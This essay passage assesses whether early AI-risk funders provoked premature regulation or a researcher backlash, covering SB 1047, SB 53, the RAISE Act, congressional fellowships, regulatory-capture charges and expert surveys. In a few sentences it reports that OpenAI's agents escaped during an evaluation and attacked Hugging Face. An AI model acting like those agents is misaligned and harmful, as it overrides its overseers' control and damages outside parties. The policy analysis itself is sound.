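They will soon have more evidence. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Mowshowitz worries that some people are overreacting, and wants plans that would still work if 2027 is uneventful. On the figures in the first table, a failed 50% forecast should lower a listener's trust from 50% to 34%, far more than any 10% forecast could. If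 governments or companies slow AI down, as all three want, the forecasts will not get a fair test, and critics may well call them false alarms anyway.

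## Did the work bring premature regulation or a political backlash?

Many people who warn about AI now want governments to slow it down. In 2015, Open Philanthropy's staff thought it was too early even to ask for regulation and worried that their grants might help cause it. By 2023, the man who ran its governance grants was proposing that companies need a licence to build the most advanced models.

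The fear of premature regulation has mostly not come true. Groups that Open Philanthropy had funded helped promote AI laws, but California's governor vetoed the most ambitious one, and the laws that followed are mild enough that nobody seems to have shown they slowed anything. There was a political backlash, though much of the hostility came from investors, politicians and AI companies rather than the angry AI researchers Karnofsky had worried about.

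### Three reasons to expect less regulation

Open Philanthropy's 2015 report said that people understood the risks and the policy options poorly, so "advocating for regulation would be premature". The staff admitted that supporting the field could provoke unwarranted rules. They guessed that it would more probably prevent them, for three reasons:

1. If people thought harder about policy, governments would be more likely to regulate only when they needed to.
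2. Governments might regulate AI eventually whatever funders did, and early attention could make the rules more thoughtful.
3. Technical research was especially unlikely to lead to regulation. If computer scientists seemed to be paying attention to the risks, other people would see less need for rules.

The third reason looks weak in hindsight. Leading computer scientists did start paying attention, and several then asked for regulation. The staff had expected scientists to reassure people that the problem was being dealt with, but many said that nobody knew how to solve it.

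The second reason has held up much better. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, well before ChatGPT, and focused it mainly on uses such as hiring and policing. American states have also passed many laws on deepfakes and other present problems that have little to do with fear of losing control of AI.

Karnofsky was gloomier in 2016. He thought exaggerated attention to AI had already made premature regulation "a live risk", and he feared that people paid to study misuse would seek still more attention. He was still interested in supporting institutions that would analyse whether governments should act, even if those institutions spent the foreseeable future arguing against government action.

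### From doubt to twelve proposals

In 2020 Open Philanthropy was funding AI governance work without having decided whether regulation would help. Muehlhauser wrote in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* that tighter rules in America and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or might increase it by favouring countries with lower safety standards. He was just as unsure whether faster AI development would be good or bad.

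He called this "sign uncertainty", meaning that a funder cannot tell whether success would help or hurt. For example, a $1 million grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of doing nothing would produce 40 units on average, at $25,000 each. If it instead had a 30% chance of doing nothing and a 30% chance of causing 100 units of harm, the average would fall to 10 units, at $100,000 each.

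Open Philanthropy therefore paid mostly for research, advice to governments, and training for people who might later work on policy. Its grantees included the research group GovAI and the Wilson Center, which ran AI seminars for congressional staff.

Muehlhauser gave a more ambitious example of what such work could achieve. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a group that studied what might happen to its nuclear weapons. Carnegie's president arranged for Ash Carter and his co-authors to brief Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, and Carter then helped draft their bill. By 2013 the resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. Few people now object that foundations paid for the expertise behind that law, but someone who thinks the danger from AI is imaginary will find it much more sinister when foundations do the same for AI laws.

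In April 2023, the month after the pause letter, Muehlhauser (2023) supported regulation in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*. He suggested licences for developing frontier models and for assembling large clusters of chips, export controls on the models, independent safety tests, incident reports, clearer liability, and an emergency off switch for data centres. In a paragraph added the next day, he wrote that America generally over-regulates, but that AI was different because half the experts who answered a survey saw a reasonable chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

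He also warned that the ideas were his own, that none was ready to become law, and that any of them might do more harm than good.

Muehlhauser's view of how fast AI should develop was a bigger change. In 2016 Karnofsky had listed slower AI development among the downsides of regulation. Muehlhauser saw extra time as a benefit, and had come to weakly oppose subsidies for American AI research, partly because they would probably make powerful AI arrive sooner. But he cared less about slowing AI immediately than about giving governments the ability to slow it during the most dangerous period.

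The economist Tyler Cowen attacked the list that month in Marginal Revolution's *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023). He thought security features on chips would amount to total surveillance of computing and push activity underground, and that the proposal would hurt effective altruism's reputation. Seven years earlier, Karnofsky had also made the point about driving research underground.

Muehlhauser was also on Anthropic's board, which he disclosed, though he had no shares and the company did not pay him. Licensing would have restricted Anthropic too, but an established company can usually afford the lawyers and paperwork more easily than a newcomer. A suspicious reader could therefore see the proposals as a way to protect Anthropic.

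### The bill that California's governor vetoed

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, is the best test of Karnofsky's fear about grantees who seek attention. Open Philanthropy gave it three grants totaling $11.1 million. The first was $5.16 million in November 2022, according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* (2022). The second was $4.03 million in April 2023, and the last was $1.87 million in October 2023. Open Philanthropy (2023) called the last one an "exit grant" that would support the centre for about a year.

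In May 2023 the centre published the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction. In February 2024 state senator Scott Wiener introduced a bill called SB 1047. The centre's political arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, co-sponsored it with two other advocacy groups, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action.

The whole campaign for the bill took place in the year the exit grant was meant to cover. Open Philanthropy had given the money to the charity for general support, not to the Action Fund for lobbying, and had decided to stop funding the charity before the bill existed. Still, the grants helped build an organisation whose staff and reputation were useful to the campaign. People also moved between these groups. Nathan Calvin, who had helped Muehlhauser research the story of Nunn and Lugar, was the Action Fund's senior policy counsel by 2024.

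So events followed much of the path Karnofsky had feared. A grantee drew the world's attention to AI risk, and within a year its political arm backed a bill.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million to train. Its separate rules for computing companies applied to clusters that could do at least 10²⁰ calculations a second. A cluster at that threshold would need about 12 days at its theoretical top speed to do 10²⁶ calculations.

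Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety plan. The plan would have had to include tests of whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general, who could have sued. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance each year.

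The legislators made some allowance for companies that publish their models. Developers had to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled, and harm caused by information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere did not count under the bill. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the bill also provided from the start for a public computing cluster and a state body to oversee the largest models.

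Both houses passed the bill in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Newsom (2024) objected that it singled out models by their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give people "a false sense of security". He also objected that it would impose strict standards on a large model even when someone used it for something trivial. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing. But he agreed that there was a problem to solve, and he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

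CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, thanked Governor Newsom for the veto and said the bill would have "stifled AI innovation". Wiener complained that Newsom had criticized the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, includes his reply and reports that more than 70 academics supported the bill, including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks. Over 120 employees of leading AI companies also supported it.

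Wiener had a point, since a bill that also covered small models would have burdened far more companies. But Newsom's objections are consistent, because a law can be too strict with harmless uses of a large model and also miss a dangerous small one.

### What became law

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener drew on their report for a milder bill, SB 53. Its sponsors were Encode (formerly Encode Justice) and Economic Security California Action. Writing for Open Philanthropy while SB 53 was still a proposal, Berger and Oehlsen listed it in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* among the work they valued, some of which they had funded. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after he vetoed the first bill, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to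 Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*.

The table compares these laws with Muehlhauser's ideas and the vetoed bill.

| Requirement | Muehlhauser, 2023 | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence to develop the largest models | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ability to shut models down | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Checks by an outside auditor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
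| Reports of serious incidents | Yes | Yes | Usually within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Published safety plan | Not on his list | Yes | Yes | Yes |

SB 53 mainly requires the largest companies to publish and follow a safety plan. It also protects employees who report serious dangers. A violation can cost a company up to $1 million.

Europe's rules are broader. Its AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. The Future of Life Institute, which early funders had supported, lobbied for the Act to cover such models and probably had some influence, although ChatGPT would have made the models hard to leave out. In July 2026, the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* reported that an amendment had postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, to December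 2027 and August 2028.

The federal government has done much less. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. In September 2026 he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police", and it cannot be enforced in court.

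There is no good evidence that any of these rules has slowed the development of advanced AI. METR estimated that in October 2026, after SB 53 had applied for nine months, Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it used to. OpenAI did pause some of its training in 2026, but that was after its own agents misbehaved. The rules might still have had small, undetectable effects, for example by taking up safety staff's time.

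### Too early, or too late and too weak?

People who think the rules came too early can point to Europe, where legislators postponed part of the Act before companies had to comply with it. They can also argue that a threshold such as 10²⁶ calculations will become outdated, because better methods let developers build equally capable models with less computing. A company may then have to follow different rules in California, New York and Europe, all based on a measure that no longer identifies the dangerous models.

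Critics on the other side say governments left companies to regulate themselves until the danger had arrived. Calvin called the veto of SB 1047 a "dangerous gamble with the public's safety". Since then, OpenAI's agents have attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 but has now asked for mandatory national rules, Reuters reported in September 2026. It may have changed its mind about the danger. It may also prefer one national law to many state laws, especially one it can help write.

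The vetoed bill would probably have brought more outside scrutiny of OpenAI without preventing the Hugging Face attack. Its definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had asked for, if this clearly raised the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI might have had to report the attack to the attorney general. An auditor might also have already examined the company's safety plan. But the bill's ban on using a model that posed an unreasonable risk did not apply to training or reasonable evaluation, and the agents escaped during an evaluation. OpenAI was also able to shut them down without a law that required it.

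The complaint that the rules are too weak seems better founded than the complaint that they came too early, at least for the most advanced models. The laws that passed require little that leading companies had not already promised to do, so they have imposed little burden even if the danger turns out to be exaggerated. SB 1047 is harder to judge because its burden would have depended on how strictly courts interpreted "unreasonable risk".

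### Fellows in Congress

The backlash in Washington began before any of these laws. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding a network of AI advisers there. Lazzaro (2023), summarising the story for Fortune, wrote that the funder was "covertly wielding influence" by paying the salaries of more than a dozen fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. She also stressed Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic.

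The Horizon Institute for Public Service ran the fellowship at the centre of the dispute. The institute trains people with technical knowledge, mostly of AI and biotechnology, and helps them find one- or two-year placements, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy was its first funder. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* puts the initial grant at $2.9 million. Its headline shows that the accusation continued after the Biden administration ended.

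Horizon answers that policymakers struggle to keep up with new technology and need staff who understand it. That is true, and Congress has long accepted fellows whose salaries come from outside groups. "Covertly" also seems too strong a word for a funder that publishes many of its grants. But a voter who wrote to a senator about AI would not have known that an adviser's salary came from a donor that had firm views on AI and whose main backer had invested in Anthropic.

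Nobody has shown that a fellow changed a particular law to suit Open Philanthropy. The Examiner says effective altruists and national security hawks both tend to favour export controls on advanced chips, but America had already imposed major controls in October 2022, when Horizon was just starting. The fellows could have more subtly influenced which dangers their offices took seriously, but outsiders can hardly measure that.

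Berger and Oehlsen say they try to support experts who disagree with them and with each other. They cite two studies by groups they had funded. One found that language models could help people with little laboratory training to develop new pathogens, and the other found that current models did not much increase the risk of a biological attack. This is a decent reply to the charge that the funder buys conclusions, but a weaker one to the complaint that its funding determines which questions policymakers in Washington consider, since both studies were about catastrophic risk.

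### The charge of regulatory capture

Anthropic became the main target two years later. On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist then serving as the White House's AI adviser, accused it of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means an industry bending regulation to its own advantage. Pietsch (2025) reports in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that Sacks was replying to a post by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, and that he also said the company was "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting startups.

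Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Nolan (2025) reports in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Amodei also rejected the charge and aligned himself with Vice President Vance's position on AI, and that LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman defended the company.

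Sacks's claim about startups fits the laws poorly. The main duties in SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so Anthropic has obligations that small rivals don't. Anthropic is also very unlikely to have been the main cause of state regulation. Newsom wrote in his veto message that in the previous 30 days he had signed over a dozen bills on specific, known risks from AI.

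The suspicion behind the charge is more reasonable, because a company can honestly fear a technology and still prefer the rules that suit it best. Anthropic benefits when customers see it as the responsible company, and some of Muehlhauser's proposals could have protected established laboratories.

### Campaign money and subpoenas

In August 2025 other opponents, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a political committee that announced more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the AI industry. That is about nine times the total of Open Philanthropy's three grants to the Center for AI Safety. One of the committee's first targets was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's legislature and was running for Congress.

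People who favoured regulation formed their own political committees, and Anthropic gave $20 million to an allied group, Public First Action, in February 2026. Donors who had once worried that publicity would politicise the subject now had allies and opponents paying for election advertisements. Berger and Oehlsen wanted AI safety to stay bipartisan, and campaign spending on this scale makes that harder, even when each side supports candidates from both parties.

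OpenAI instead subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it, during its legal fight with Musk. Calvin, by then Encode's general counsel, said in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had brought a subpoena to his home, and that OpenAI wanted his private messages about SB 53. He accused the company of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics, and said Musk did not fund Encode. OpenAI replied that Encode had supported Musk's side in court, so it was fair to ask who was paying for the campaign.

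OpenAI had some reason to wonder about Musk, who had given millions to the Future of Life Institute in 2015 and was suing to undo OpenAI's restructuring. But messages about a state safety bill had little to do with whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. A small charity may hesitate to criticise a company if it expects to face legal costs for doing so.

The AI industry would have fought costly regulation whoever proposed it, as most industries do. The early funders probably influenced how it fought more than whether it fought. Their donors, fellows, advocates and company founders formed a small circle, which opponents could easily portray as a hidden network, and Muehlhauser's seat on Anthropic's board made that more believable. A funder could have answered the accusation better if it had kept its policy staff off company boards.

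So far the hostility has not kept AI safety out of government for long. Anthropic was one of the companies that signed the accord with Trump in September 2026, less than a year after Sacks accused it of fear-mongering. The attack on Hugging Face two months earlier probably did more to change attitudes than anything funders paid for.

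## Did machine learning researchers turn against the subject?

The attacks on Anthropic and Open Philanthropy came mainly from investors and politicians, but in 2016 Karnofsky had worried about driving away the researchers who build AI. Donors could not make machine learning safer without them.

Most researchers do not seem to have turned against the subject. In surveys, a larger share of them want more safety research than did in 2016. About half the respondents to the latest large survey gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction or something comparably bad. Few of those invited replied, so the figures are less reliable than they look. A few famous researchers and a number of prominent scholars of AI ethics did become openly hostile.

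### Anger and contempt

Karnofsky feared that the prospect of regulation would make some researchers hostile, and that research without leading scientists' support would make the subject look unserious.

Contempt for weak research is harder to observe than anger over regulation, which people express in public. A doctoral student may avoid a subject because her supervisor thinks it is silly, without any funder hearing about it.

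Open Philanthropy believed that one of its own grantees, MIRI, had already caused some of this quiet damage. On its public page about a $500,000 grant to MIRI in 2016, it complained that MIRI often communicated in "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic ways". It believed that this had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the problem of giving AI the right values, and that others had become reluctant to work on AI risk for fear of being associated with MIRI. It also mentioned unprofessional behaviour by MIRI's staff and saw a risk of more such harm.

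The page gives no examples and no estimate of how many researchers MIRI had put off. Still, Open Philanthropy's staff had spent months talking to researchers, and they had little reason to make up something embarrassing about a group they were about to fund.

They also had doubts about MIRI's research. Four technical advisers, seven computer science professors and a graduate student reviewed recent papers that MIRI had picked as noteworthy. Daniel Dewey, who ran the AI risk programme, spent about 100 hours studying the group's research plans. The advisers' discussion suggested that the work was about what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Open Philanthropy therefore decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers.

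Open Philanthropy gave the smaller sum for several reasons. Hardly anyone was clearly qualified to judge MIRI's work, so the reviewers could easily be wrong. MIRI had been writing about the values problem in depth since 2001, when few others were, and had inspired people who went on to do useful work. Some of its staff were also moving towards machine learning. Open Philanthropy chose the amount partly to signal that it saw substantial value in MIRI but did not fully endorse it.

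A grant of half a million dollars was a poor way to express mixed feelings about MIRI. People who read the page would learn about the reservations, but a professor who already thought MIRI disreputable might hear only that a major funder was paying it.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI much more, $3.75 million over three years, or about half of MIRI's budget. It explained that a machine learning researcher generally regarded in the field as outstanding had reviewed one MIRI result very positively. Its advisers were still sceptical on balance. Karnofsky had warned against promoting research without the support of leading scientists, and one researcher's positive review was not much support. Open Philanthropy could answer that it was betting on a small chance that MIRI's unusual approach would prove extremely valuable, and that it now funded enough other work that nobody would mistake MIRI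 for its favourite.

By then, a researcher who cared about AI risk but disliked MIRI had alternatives. In June 2016 Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers (Amodei, Christiano, Olah and Steinhardt) and two co-authors published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which explained accident risks with examples such as a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase. Ordinary machine learning researchers could run experiments on such problems without taking a view on extinction. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey (2017) said that the largest academic grants had gone to groups led by Stuart Russell at Berkeley and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal, both leading figures in the field. These alternatives probably limited whatever harm MIRI's reputation did.

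### Twenty-five conversations

In the spring of 2016, Karnofsky and his colleagues asked researchers what they thought. They approached people they did not know well and made a special effort to find sceptics. By the time Karnofsky reported on this, they had requested 35 conversations and held 25, about three-quarters of them with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at companies.

They met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected. Most of the researchers had not thought much about the risks, but those who had a view generally supported the funder's aims. A couple were highly sceptical, and a few prominent researchers who might also have been sceptical declined to talk.

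Those refusals could change the result substantially. Two of the 25 people who talked were strong sceptics, or 8%. If all ten who refused were also strong sceptics, the share would be 12 out of 35, or 34%. Those who did talk also knew that the interviewer planned to give away money in their field, which gave them a good reason to be polite.

The talks are still decent evidence that the subject had not become taboo. A year later Dewey said that finding common ground with researchers had been easier than expected. Some thought developers would solve the safety problems anyway while making AI useful, others thought work on them was overdue, and most were probably in between.

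### What researchers said in surveys

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. The group began as a project at MIRI and has received money from Open Philanthropy, so it is part of the AI risk community whose reputation is being assessed here.

Researchers taking the survey have answered two main kinds of question about disaster. In one, they suppose that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divide 100% probability among five outcomes that range from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". In the other, which has several versions, they estimate the probability that future AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

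| Survey taken | Replies | Response rate | Question | Median answer | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | Extremely bad outcome | 5% | |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | Extremely bad outcome | 5% | 48% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | Extremely bad outcome | 5% | 38% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | Extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 41% to 51%, depending on the version |
| December 2024 | 2,052 | 10% | Extinction or disempowerment | 10% | 51% |

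The figures for 2023 come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), as IFLScience quoted it, and from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Not every respondent answered every question. AI Impacts published the last survey only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts kept 1,580 replies after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

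On the question about extremely bad outcomes, concern fell between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, although ChatGPT and the pause letter had appeared between them. But AI Impacts had also expanded the survey from two conferences to six conferences and journals, so the fall may only be due to the change in who was asked.

The later rise in the median from 5% to 10% makes the change in opinion look larger than it was. People usually answer such questions with round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when the share answering 10% or more rises from 49% to 51%. The average answer to the general version of the question rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

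Researchers also disagree widely. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of those who answered in December 2024 put the probability at 1% or less and a quarter put it at 25% or more, and he concludes that the field "can't agree on anything". This is fairly good news for those who feared alienating researchers, because most researchers who found the subject disreputable would probably answer zero.

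AI Impacts also asked researchers whether society should give AI safety research more priority, which bears more directly on Karnofsky's fear. The share who said it should rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022, 70% in 2023 and 72% in December 2024. If early warnings had made the subject disreputable, this support should have fallen.

Nearly all of the rise came before ChatGPT. Open Philanthropy was funding professors, doctoral students and workshops in the field during those years, so its money may have helped. But AI was also improving rapidly, and many people were learning about biased algorithms. AI Impacts defines safety research broadly enough to appeal to someone who has never worried about extinction.

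Researchers who support safety research do not necessarily want AI progress to slow down. When researchers were asked in December 2024 what pace of progress would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose faster than now, 34% chose slower, and 29% chose the current pace. A campaign for a slowdown could therefore easily annoy a third of the field, even if most researchers like safety research.

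### Different questions, different worries

AI researchers appear much less concerned about extinction in other surveys. One survey of more than 4,000 researchers let them name their greatest worry in their own words. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% named existential risk, which did not make the top ten.

This is consistent with AI Impacts' findings. A researcher can think AI has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe and still worry most about something that is already happening. When AI Impacts asked about scenarios for the next 30 years, 83% of researchers said that false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Donors who hoped to make AI risk the field's main concern have not succeeded, but 46% is a large share for an idea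 that leading researchers once found embarrassing.

The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* sound more alarmed. They judged that 18 of 24 kinds of risk each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed. However, a loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, and a single hurricane can cost that much.

Between 1 and 9 October 2026, a few weeks after Amodei had called for slower progress, Cybernews ran a smaller poll of 103 people who had contributed to AI papers. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that over four in ten gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe this century. Nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most powerful models, and another 15.7% wanted a temporary halt. Together, that is well above the 34% who preferred a slower pace in AI Impacts' survey, and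 the events of 2026 may have changed some minds. But a random sample of 103 has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* also describes an online survey open to people who had written unreviewed papers as well as reviewed ones, so the respondents may not be comparable with those in AI Impacts' survey.

The Swedish newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of human extinction, or a comparable loss of control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at the same Swedish university put the risk at 60% to 80%, while others called the evidence very weak or said nobody knew enough to give a number.

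### Who bothers to reply?

Ninety per cent of the researchers AI Impacts invited to take its latest survey did not respond. If people who worry about AI were more likely to respond, the results exaggerate how worried the field is. A commenter raised this objection when AI Impacts announced its 2023 results on the Effective Altruism Forum.

The size of the problem depends on how much likelier they were to reply. Suppose worried researchers, meaning those who would give at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similar, were *k* times as likely to reply as everyone else. Since they made up 51% of the replies, their true share of the field is

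0.51 / (0.51 + 0.49*k*).

| How likely worried researchers were to reply, compared with others | Their true share of the field |
|---|---|
| Half as likely | 68% |
| Equally likely | 51% |
| Twice as likely | 34% |
| Five times as likely | 17% |

For the true share of worried researchers to be below 10%, they would have to be more than nine times as likely to reply as other researchers, which seems implausible. So the survey cannot establish that half the field is this worried, but it is good evidence that more than a small minority is.

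Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the surveys, because those companies now publish less in the places where AI Impacts finds people to invite. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, argued in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings had led people to underestimate how robust the method is. Her team also compared groups in the 2023 survey and found that most had replied at similar rates. The team could check this for traits like country or seniority, which it could look up for people who never answered, but not for their opinions.

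Some researchers declined to take the survey because they objected to its questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, read the questions in 2023 and declined because he thought many of them assumed the outlook of people who fear extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the survey on similar grounds. Refusals like Dietterich's remove sceptics from the results, as the refusals of 2016 did.

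Self-selection can have a large effect on the answers. Before the talk at Harvard in March 2026, the audience, a much more self-selected group, answered a question adapted from AI Impacts' survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports an average answer of 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among researchers in 2023. The wording differed slightly and AI had improved since 2023, but people who attend a talk on AI risk are also likely to be worried already.

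### Signatures

The best-known sign of support from researchers is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority". Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of other scientists and executives signed it.

Only people who agree with a statement like this sign it, so it cannot show what share of researchers agree. It does show that eminent scientists no longer feared the association Open Philanthropy had described seven years earlier. Open Philanthropy was funding the centre at the time, so donors helped make the statement possible, but they deserve less credit for the scientists' opinions. Hinton and Bengio have both said that the rapid progress of language models changed their minds. Open Philanthropy had given Bengio's group a grant in 2017, but he did not start warning the public about extinction until 2023.

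In July 2026, employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", two months before Amodei gave his essay a very similar title. Signing can be riskier for an employee than for a professor, so an employee's signature is better evidence of sincerity. But colleagues who did not sign may have disagreed with the letter, or may have agreed but feared losing their jobs, and the letter does not show which.

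Interviews have the same weakness. In 2026 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that warns about AI, published interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade admits that it found interviewees through its own contacts and that safety team members are overrepresented.

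Scientists have also begun to write their own papers on the subject. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has Hinton, Bengio, Andrew Barto (a founder of reinforcement learning) and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki among its authors. For years, people associated the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, with MIRI. This list of authors is self-selected too, but it would have been very hard to assemble in 2016.

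Concern grew in September 2026, when researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that leading figures in the field had backed him. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade did not seem unreasonable, but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

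### Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng

Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, but he did not sign the statement. In June 2023 he told the BBC that the fear of AI taking over the world was "preposterously ridiculous". He expects engineers to make AI safe gradually while building it, just as they did with aircraft, and thinks today's language models are far from human intelligence.

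In 2015 Andrew Ng, who has led AI research at Google and Baidu, compared worrying about AI risk to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

By the autumn of 2023, Ng and LeCun were also questioning other people's motives. Ng said some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with freely available models. LeCun accused Altman, Amodei and Hassabis by name of lobbying to capture AI regulation, and told Bengio and others that they were giving the lobbyists ammunition. Both later opposed California's SB 1047.

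This is close to what Karnofsky predicted, except that Ng had made up his mind years before anyone proposed a serious law. The prospect of regulation seems to have turned an intellectual disagreement into an accusation of bad faith. So if the early funders had been more polite, they would probably have faced less anger but would not have won either man over.

LeCun worked at Meta, which was giving away the weights of its models and could have lost a lot from strict rules, and Ng invests in AI companies. These interests are no reason to ignore their arguments, since many of the people warning about AI also had money or careers at stake. Many safety researchers share LeCun's fear that a few companies could end up controlling the technology.

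### The split with AI ethics

AI ethics researchers study harms such as discrimination, invasions of privacy and the mistreatment of workers. They might have been natural allies of people who wanted to restrain AI companies. In its first footnote, the pause letter cited in support a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell.

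Within days, the four objected that the letter focused on imaginary powerful minds and ignored harms that companies were already causing, including the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power. They also attacked longtermism, the view that influencing the distant future is a key moral priority, which had shaped much of the thinking behind the letter.

Karnofsky had expected trouble from researchers who opposed regulation, but these four wanted more of it. They called for rules that would require companies to be open about how they build their systems and hold them accountable for the results. They disagreed with the letter about whose suffering should come first and who gets to decide, so a funder who avoided any hint of regulation would still have faced their objections.

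Money made the resentment worse. Scientific American relays the complaint that worry about extinction distracts society from present harms, but experiments by Hoes and Gilardi give it little support. A scholar who studies biased hiring software has a more personal reason for resentment when millions of dollars go to extinction research.

Most researchers do not seem to belong to either the AI ethics camp or the AI safety camp, though both exist. In AI Impacts' latest survey, around 70% of respondents expressed substantial or extreme concern about growing inequality, a typical AI ethics worry. A similar share were as concerned about dangerous groups getting powerful tools such as engineered viruses, a typical AI safety worry, so many respondents must have had both concerns.

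### Building a field with one's own money

In 2024 Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues made a broader criticism in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They argued that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk had merged into a single community that recruits its own members and produces its own knowledge, so that each activity strengthens the other. They studied four places where this happens:

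1. Web forums and careers advice, which bring people into the community.
2. Forecasts of AI progress.
3. AI safety research.
4. Prize competitions.

They were especially concerned that members then move into companies, universities and policy groups, where they carry the community's assumptions with them.

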